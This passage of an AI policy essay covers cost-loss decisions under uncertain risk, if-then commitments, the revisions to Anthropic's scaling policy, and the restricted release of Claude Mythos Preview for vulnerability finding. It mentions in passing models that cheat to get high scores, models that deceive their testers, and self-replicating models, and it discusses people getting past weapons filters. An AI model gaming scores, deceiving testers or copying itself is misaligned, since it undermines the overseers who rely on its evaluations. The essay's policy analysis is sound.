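The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and for the worst AI risks there may be no good one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify such a number. The first is to use the frequency of similar past events, but no past event is much like human extinction from AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%.

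A forecaster's good track record is little help in judging their estimates of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, but telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

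"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of estimates of existential risk, because a democratic state owes people a justification they could reasonably accept before it limits their freedom. It also rejects multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, which can make almost any measure seem worthwhile. It recommends policies that help under a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

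A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty applies to both sides' forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no more past cases or theory to support that forecast than their opponents have for theirs. Declining to act also implies a probability. A government that refuses to spend $2 billion to prevent half of a $100 billion loss is behaving as if the chance of harm were below 4%, even if it never estimates that chance.

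A decision-maker can still avoid relying on one estimate. If estimates of the probability of some harm ranged from 0.25% to 12%, everyone in that range should accept a measure that is worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%, and nobody should accept one that is worthwhile only at 50% or more. They would disagree only about measures with thresholds in between, such as the $2 billion protection.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reach a similar compromise. Other industries set explicit limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should define such limits too, but that risk estimates are too unreliable for companies to apply the limits mechanically. A strict limit would also tempt companies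 to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies use risk estimates to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without further protection, then test for those capabilities.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. In cost-loss terms, resilience is easier to justify because its other benefits offset part of its cost. If a $2 billion programme to fix insecure software would save $1.5 billion by stopping ordinary hackers, the AI risk has to justify only the remaining $0.5 billion, and the probability of harm needed to justify acting falls from 4% to 1%.

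Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. Resilience also works better against some harms than others. Better-protected hospitals and power grids would limit the damage from a cyberattack, but it is less clear what would make a society resilient to AI systems that can outwit it.

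In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AISI, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses the number to convey that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved, without claiming that it is precise. He expects these disputes to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants AI development to pause now.

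Irving's argument is about the value of waiting. In the earlier example, waiting was worth $1.2 billion because the study had a 60% chance of clearing the risk. If that chance is close to zero, waiting saves nothing and exposes the public to more danger. Irving may be right about this for some questions, such as whether a system much more capable than any existing one would obey people. But evidence has changed the debate on other questions, such as how much AI helps novices in the laboratory. Even if waiting is useless, a pause must also reduce the risk. If it mainly handed the lead to less careful developers, *e* could be close to zero or even negative.

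Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also thinks AI development should probably slow down now, but for a different reason. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the evidence already justifies immediate action, citing models that cheat to get high scores and the attack on Hugging Face. He wants to slow down until there is enough security and oversight to be able to stop later, when stopping might matter more. This option-value argument requires less agreement than Irving's, because someone who puts the risk at 5% could still want the ability to stop.

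### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Investigators found that it had infected about 200 others at the base. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began in October, although the virus had caused no outbreaks elsewhere. In December officials stopped the programme because some people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by then, and no pandemic followed.

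Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the episode for the next administration in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, but that nobody had given officials a number. Making the vaccine was reasonable even at 2%. If it would have prevented half of the loss, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as a pandemic would have cost the country more than $13.5 billion, and the 1918 virus had killed about 675,000 Americans.

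Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized officials for treating production and vaccination as a single decision. Manufacturers needed months, so production had to start in the spring, when little was known. The decision to vaccinate could wait until the autumn, when more than six months without another outbreak had made a pandemic much less likely. Vaccination could also injure people, whereas leaving the vaccine unused would have wasted money. Later studies estimated the extra risk of Guillain-Barré at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, so vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 cases. Officials did not know about this risk in October, but they knew that any new vaccine might have rare side effects.

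David Sencer, who led the Centers for Disease Control at the time, defended the programme thirty years later in an article with Donald Millar, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). He argued against keeping the vaccine in storage because flu could spread across the country faster than officials could vaccinate people. This objection is serious, because the programme reached about 4 million people a week and would have needed a year to reach everyone at that rate. Stored vaccine shortens the lead time but doesn't eliminate it.

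But officials had options between vaccinating everyone and vaccinating no one. They could have delivered the vaccine to clinics, trained the staff and vaccinated the people most likely to die of flu first, then waited for a second outbreak before going further. This is the plan in the last row of the earlier table, in which the government starts work early but can still stop.

### How common false alarms are

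In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested critics' frequent claim that precaution leads governments to regulate many imaginary dangers. Drawing on a study they had published with a colleague in 2007, they examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of American maize. In the other cases, they judged that the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, no government had regulated, or the case did not count for some other reason.

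The count has several weaknesses. *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), by the risk analyst Tony Cox, disputed the original study in the journal that had published it. If scientists still cannot tell after decades whether a danger was real, leaving it out of the false alarms makes precaution look better than the evidence allows. The 88 cases were ones that somebody had complained about, not a sample of all regulations, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which governments raise false alarms. Most of the agency's other case studies concern warnings, such as those about asbestos, that governments ignored for too long, which makes them a poor guide to how often each kind of mistake happens.

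Even a perfect count of false alarms would not show whether governments are too cautious. If each protection costs $2 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss, a government that acts whenever the chance of harm reaches 4% would break even on the cases that only just meet that threshold. In every 25 such cases, it should expect 24 false alarms and one real danger, so it would spend $50 billion to prevent a $50 billion loss. If false alarms are as rare as Hansen and Tickner think, governments may be waiting for much stronger evidence than they should when the possible loss is large and protection is cheap.

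False alarms can also make later protection less effective, because people who remember them may refuse to cooperate. If lost trust meant that protection prevented 40% of the loss instead of 50%, the threshold for acting would rise from 4% to 5%. Officials can limit this damage by telling the public from the start how likely the harm is. People told there is a one-in-twenty chance of disaster are less likely to feel deceived when it doesn't happen than people told to expect it.

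## Fixing the trigger in advance

A government that waits for a worrying test result before deciding how to respond has to debate its response while the danger approaches, when everyone knows whose product is at stake. Officials can avoid some of this by settling the response earlier. They can do so with an if-then commitment, which is a promise to have specified protections in place if a technology reaches a specified capability, and to delay release or further development if those protections are not ready.

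### Karnofsky's example

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, credits another paper with the term. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. His main example is a model that could advise a novice on building a chemical or biological weapon. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could advise anybody would give that knowledge to people who want to make these weapons but don't know how.

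He sets the danger level at the point where a model's advice gives a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. "Substantial" might mean more than 10%, and the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Without these details, two testers could imagine different novices and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

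A model at that level would need two protections. The first would reliably stop users from getting the dangerous advice, even if they tried hard, and the second would make terrorists highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. Karnofsky describes the result he wants and leaves the method to the developer, which could train the model to refuse, filter its answers or remove the knowledge from it. A "red team" then tries to break the protections and approves them only if it fails. The developer also leaves a safety buffer below the danger level.

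Enforcement would begin inside the company, where the board would review important decisions. Outside auditors would check the company's work. Karnofsky hoped that industry standards would follow, and that legislators could write tested commitments into law after perhaps two years. He did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities for long.

The last part is an escape clause that lets a developer stop following the commitment if a rival that ignores such rules is close to building a more capable model. Under wording that METR suggested, the developer would first have to exhaust its other options, then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Nearly every company can point to a careless rival, so this admission is the main thing that keeps the clause from becoming a loophole.

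### Why people who disagree about dates can agree

Karnofsky presents the commitment as a compromise. People who think the capability is imminent expect the commitment to bring protection soon, while people who think it is decades away expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

The cost-loss rule shows why this can work. Let *q* be the chance that the capability ever appears, and let *p* now be the probability of harm once it has appeared. If the developer pays for the protection only when the capability appears, the commitment is worth making if:

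q × p × e × L > q × C

The *q* cancels out. If a protection costs $2 billion and prevents half of a possible $100 billion loss, the commitment is worthwhile when *p* is above 4%. People who put *q* at 5% and people who put it at 95% can therefore sign it for the same reason.

The agreement breaks down when some of the work has to start early. Suppose *p* is 10% and the protection needs an extra $0.5 billion of preparation now. If the capability appears, spending $2 billion at that point prevents an average loss of $5 billion, a net gain of $3 billion. The preparation is worth its cost only if *q* × $3 billion exceeds $0.5 billion, which requires *q* to be above about 17%. The person who puts *q* at 5% will refuse to pay, and the two will disagree about dates again. If-then commitments therefore resolve less of the disagreement over protections with long lead times, such as the highest levels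 of security for model weights.

The two sides also have to agree on the test. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a capability completely, so people who think the risk is huge and imminent may find any if-then commitment too weak. He also thinks these commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better.

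### Which capabilities deserve a commitment

The first AI companies to publish lists of dangerous capabilities gave little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria:

1. There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm.
2. The protections are hard to build. If they are quick and cheap, developers should just adopt them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.
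3. The possible damage is very high, meaning some real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
4. The description is precise enough for testers to design a decisive test from it.
5. The capability might appear fairly soon.

The third criterion has to hold even after society has reacted. AI that is good at fraud might not meet it, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents, before losses grew too large.

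Karnofsky sketched six capabilities that might serve as triggers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one involving novices and the other state programmes with moderate resources. Two concern cyberattacks, and the remaining two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

For the fourth criterion he proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model passed, its developer would have no practical way left to show that it was harmless, so the developer should assume it might well be dangerous and act. The rule sets in advance what to assume when the evidence is inconclusive, which the quick biology tests never did.

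Limit evals are slow, though. Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year and tested only some of the necessary skills. A limit eval can confirm that a model has reached the danger level, but a quicker signal has to trigger work on the protections.

### Anthropic's first trigger

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be like.

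Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable.

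In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, including filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for material about weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with these improvements, saying it made staff treat protections as a requirement for launching a model. The company also says it found that it could run them at a reasonable cost. This is its own account, and nobody can know what it would have built without the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

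Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. But it was unclear whether its models had crossed the thresholds, so the evidence was too weak to persuade them. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

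Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone, and cited RAND's view that the top level of security would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 in a way that was easy to satisfy, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

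Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason, which is that staff are under pressure to declare that no model has crossed a line if crossing it forces their company to stop. This is plausible, and it is a problem for any trigger judged by the people who would bear its consequences. But instead of removing the consequences, the company could let somebody else make the judgement.

Critics reply that Anthropic abandoned its promise just as the promise began to constrain it. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, includes the change in a list of complaints about the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices it had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions aggressively.

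The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. A rewrite of this size must have taken longer than two weeks, so that one result probably did not cause it. But Anthropic itself says it restructured the policy before reaching levels whose requirements it expected to be very hard to meet on its own.

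The critics' best evidence is that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the situation that motivated the change, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". An escape clause like METR's would have covered that situation and kept the promise in force until it arose. Anthropic can answer that a promise it expected to break would have misled people who relied on it. In 2024, Karnofsky also described such commitments as prototypes that might look ill-conceived within a year or two.

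### What Anthropic still promises

Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
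- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the temptation to hurry is greatest. They also don't apply if Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, so this uncertainty now releases the company from its promise to delay. In May 2025, by contrast, doubt about a model was enough for Anthropic to bring in the protections.

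Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 clarified that it remains free to do so. New rules also require both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Since version 3.2, the trust can also demand an outside review of the company's risk reports.

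Anthropic now publishes goals with dates in place of some of the old requirements. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

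A dated goal is easy to check, although here Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. But the date stays fixed even if capabilities advance faster than expected. If a model had reached the danger level in July, work finished in October would have been three months too late, even though it was ahead of schedule.

Anthropic has slowed down since it dropped the promise. In November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

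So a company can pause without having committed to it in advance. But a government or competitor would have struggled to predict this pause from the published policy, and can't count on another. Much of a trigger's value is its predictability, which lets others plan around it.

### What starts action early in other frameworks and laws

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also link protections to capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require or encourage developers to write such frameworks. The table compares them by what triggers action before a model reaches the danger level.

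| Framework or law | What starts action early | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed test result | Risk reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | A model passes a preset mark on a quick test | A closer investigation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | A test suggests that a model may reach a critical level before the next test | An assessment of how close the model is, and a response plan |
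| EU Code of Practice | Checkpoints the developer chooses, such as a date or an amount of computing power | Lighter tests |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's own framework specifies | Whatever the developer's own framework specifies |

Google DeepMind's rule comes closest to a trigger with a calculated margin, but the margin covers only the interval between tests. If the company tests every three months, the alert gives at most three months' warning. A protection that takes eight months to put in place would then be at least five months late, unless the company held the model back.

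Under its first framework, from 2023, which Karnofsky quotes, OpenAI would tighten its security if a model reached a "high" level of risk or if the company forecast that one would. The forecast trigger suits slow protections better than a test of an existing model does, because the company can start work that takes years before the risky model exists.

Developers who sign the EU code must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. This is nearly all the information a planner needs to decide when to start building protections. But the code does not require developers to compare the time left before the forecast date with the time their protections take to build, or to start work when the two get close. Signing is also voluntary, although the EU's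 underlying AI law is binding.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must describe their thresholds but can set them wherever they like. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow SB 53 closely, and neither law requires a forecast.

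These laws make it riskier to ignore a published promise, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin calls it weaker than the main policy and complains that it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, California can enforce only the weaker document.

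### Moving goalposts

A developer that writes its own trigger can also rewrite it. Anthropic has done so several times, with a reason each time:

- In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finishing one three days late. It said that the shorter interval had produced rushed tests.
- In the same revision it replaced a fixed safety buffer with general requirements, because testers could not yet predict how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the old one.
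- In May 2025, the month it switched on ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and much less from a few employees stealing a model.
- In April and July 2026 it revised its definition of "dramatic acceleration" in AI research, which had proved hard to pin down.

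Not every change loosened the policy. In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Several of the reasons for the changes are also good, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company has learned something or wants to avoid a burden, because it would publish much the same explanation either way. The July revision took effect a week before the date by which, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

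One proposed remedy is the "retroactive" if-then commitment. Developers and governments would ask what they would have promised a few years ago, and keep that promise now. Someone in 2020 might well have said that development should stop if AI models began to deceive their testers or to write most of the code for their successors. People get used to each new capability as it arrives, and by then they also have money at stake, so their earlier judgement may have been more honest.

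One objection is that nobody made these promises, so anyone can imagine that their past self would have agreed with them. People in the past also knew less. In 2023 Anthropic set a threshold that would have required its ASL-3 protections for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later it decided that these abilities did not call for such strong protections, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. If the company was right, keeping the old promise would have spent effort on a small danger. Its critics could answer that they don't trust a company to make that judgement about itself.

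A narrower version would start from the promises that companies have published instead of imaginary ones. A developer that wanted to loosen a trigger would have to say what it had learned since writing it, and an outsider would judge whether that justified the change. SB 53 already requires part of this, since a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers could also agree that stricter triggers take effect immediately and looser ones only after six months. A company could then still correct its mistakes, but it could not loosen a trigger just before its next model reached it.

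### A checklist for a usable trigger

Suppose, as before, that the danger level is a time horizon of sixteen hours, the doubling time is four months, and testing, reporting and building the protection take twelve months in total. A usable trigger for this danger would have five properties:

1. It is measurable. The commitment names the set of tasks, the success rate and the effort testers must make to get the model's best performance. It also says what happens if the result is unclear. Anthropic's precaution in 2025 suggests a good default, which is to treat an unclear result as a crossing.
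2. It is early. Work starts when the best model reaches two hours, three doublings below the danger level. If some of the preparation takes longer than twelve months, a forecast has to start that part.
3. It is achievable. The developer can build the promised protection with its own staff and money, or has a written agreement with whoever must help. A company is likely to rewrite a promise that it cannot keep.
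4. Somebody owns it. A named person declares that a model has crossed the line and has the authority to start the work. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about risk reports. Someone who does not answer for the company's sales would be under less pressure to find that nothing had happened.
5. It has a review date. Officials recalculate the trigger every few months, and sooner if a new model exceeds the forecast. If the doubling time falls from four months to three, the trigger has to fall from two hours to one. If the best model is already above one hour, the work should start that day.

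## Turning a warning into faster protection

A government that learns a danger is near will rarely have the staff or money to speed up every protection. To choose among them, officials need a rough estimate of how much loss each would prevent if it were finished a month sooner. Suppose a harm would cost $100 billion, a protection would prevent half of that, and the harm has a 1% chance of arriving in any given month. Finishing the protection a month sooner then prevents an average loss of 1% × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much extra to do so.

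The money also has to go to the step that is holding up the rest. If a protection needs both inspectors and equipment, and the equipment takes eight months to arrive, training the inspectors in three months instead of six won't put the protection in place any sooner.

### Which protections to speed up

Officials can rank protections by lead time, by what would be lost if the warning proved false, and by how many risks they cover. The table ranks six measures against dangerous AI this way. The lead times for securing model weights are the published estimates mentioned earlier, and the other entries are rough judgements.

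| Measure | Lead time | Cost if the warning is false | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Days | Lost sales and benefits, growing every month | Misuse of that one model |
| Safeguards on models | Weeks to months, longer if they need new research | Some harmless requests refused | Misuse through the developer's own service |
| Security of model weights | Six months to five years | High, and hard to recover | Theft of the model for any purpose |
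| Software repair | Weeks to months for each flaw | Low | Cyberattacks, with or without AI |
| Screening of DNA orders | Months for a company, years for a law | Low | Biological attacks that need made-to-order DNA |
| Medical stockpiles | Months to years | Moderate, since supplies expire | Epidemics of any origin |

Software repair and DNA screening come first in this ranking. They cost little if the warning is false, so under the cost-loss rule even weak evidence justifies them. In DNA screening, companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism. One company can start screening fairly quickly, but a customer it turns away can try a company that doesn't screen. Getting every company to screen is the slow part, and extra effort would help most there.

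Stockpiles of masks and medicines cost more, but they also help in a natural epidemic. They have to exist before the emergency because every country will want the same supplies once it starts. Securing model weights protects against fewer risks and takes the longest.

A developer can decide within a day to restrict a release and can reverse the decision just as easily. But the restriction's drawbacks grow the longer it lasts, and it doesn't repair anything. It is useful mainly because it gives people time to finish the other measures.

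Safeguards on models are the easiest to build in stages. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies treat risk management as they treat their products, by putting out an imperfect version early and improving it. He thinks rigorous methods could otherwise take decades. This approach suits a filter on a model's answers, which a developer can update at any time. It suits legislation less well because, as Karnofsky acknowledges, every revision is a new political fight. He suggests that legislators leave the details to companies or set up expert institutes with limited powers. A company might also use a weak first version of a safeguard to justify releasing a model it would otherwise have delayed.

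### The adaptation buffer

Holding back one model doesn't stop other developers from building similar ones. In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, proposed the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argued that society should use this time to prepare, because efforts to stop the capability from spreading are unlikely to work for long.

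The buffer ends, at the latest, when someone publishes the weights of a model with the capability, because nobody can enforce safeguards on it after that. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the best open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

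Both ends of the range come from GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks that each test one skill, it matched closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Such simulations are closer to what a real attacker has to do, but AISI considers them weaker evidence because it has only a few.

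Other estimates of the lag vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts it at about four months for AI capabilities in general. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on tests in five subject areas, while AISI put the same model five months behind on short cyber tasks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models on some tests of investigating attacks and finding flaws.

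A planner should use the shorter estimates, for the same reason that the median forecast is the wrong deadline. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined attacker might get slightly more out of them. The buffer would also end immediately if someone stole the first model's weights.

Repairs take up part of the buffer. Suppose defenders need a month to confirm and report a software flaw, two weeks to write a patch, and six weeks for most users to install it. The whole repair then takes three months. If writing the patch takes three months instead, the whole repair takes five and a half.

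| Adaptation buffer | Time left if repair takes 3 months | Time left if repair takes 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | None, and the repair is 1.5 months late |
| 7 months | 4 months | 1.5 months |

The time left is how long defenders can keep finding flaws and still repair them before attackers have the same tools. If the buffer is four months and a quick repair takes three, defenders will repair in time only the flaws they find in the first month. An organisation that gets access to the new model two months late will not finish any repairs in time.

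### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic tried to use an adaptation buffer deliberately. It already had a warning from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found 22 flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025.

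On 7 April Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. The company's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

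Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but an outside tester's results broadly supported them. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, though the network was undefended.

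Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. (Open-source software is software whose code anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

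According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June. Many of the organisations work in power, water and healthcare. Since 6 October, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

### How many flaws people found and how many they repaired

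By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that the slow steps were now confirming flaws, reporting them and writing patches, rather than finding them.

Organisations that owned their code could fix flaws fairly quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Business customers using a weaker Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this mostly to the customers fixing their own code.

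Open-source projects were much slower. Anthropic had told their maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws by 22 May, and the maintainers had patched 75. That number is low partly because many of the reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But maintainers also took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

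The backlog then grew. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but Anthropic was sending about 650 reports a month while maintainers released about 100 patches. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the open reports, although some will turn out to be mistaken.

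Most of the model's findings had not even reached a maintainer. Of 37,966 possible flaws, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this human review is what limits its pace. It sent nearly two thirds of its reports to maintainers without outside review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for all the findings. They get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

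Outsiders dispute some of these figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. He also found 1,654 duplicates. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 described no security flaw.

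Severity ratings may also be too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers who cannot trust the ratings have to read every report to find the urgent ones, which slows them down.

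### How soon other models caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in AISI's tests in the same month as Mythos Preview. The buffer remained because OpenAI still controlled access to the model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

An open-weight model may have reached that level sooner. Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold Mythos Preview had set. Z.ai appears to have published the model's weights by about early September, five months after Anthropic's announcement. Lambert follows open models closely but says he is no expert on cybersecurity, so his judgment is weaker evidence than AISI's tests of GLM-5.2.

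If he is right, the first partners had about five months and the organisations that joined in June had about three. Since repairs take three months, the later group could protect itself only against flaws it found almost immediately. Anthropic had reasons to expand slowly, because each new member was another place where someone could steal or misuse access, but the delay used up about two of the five months.

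### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

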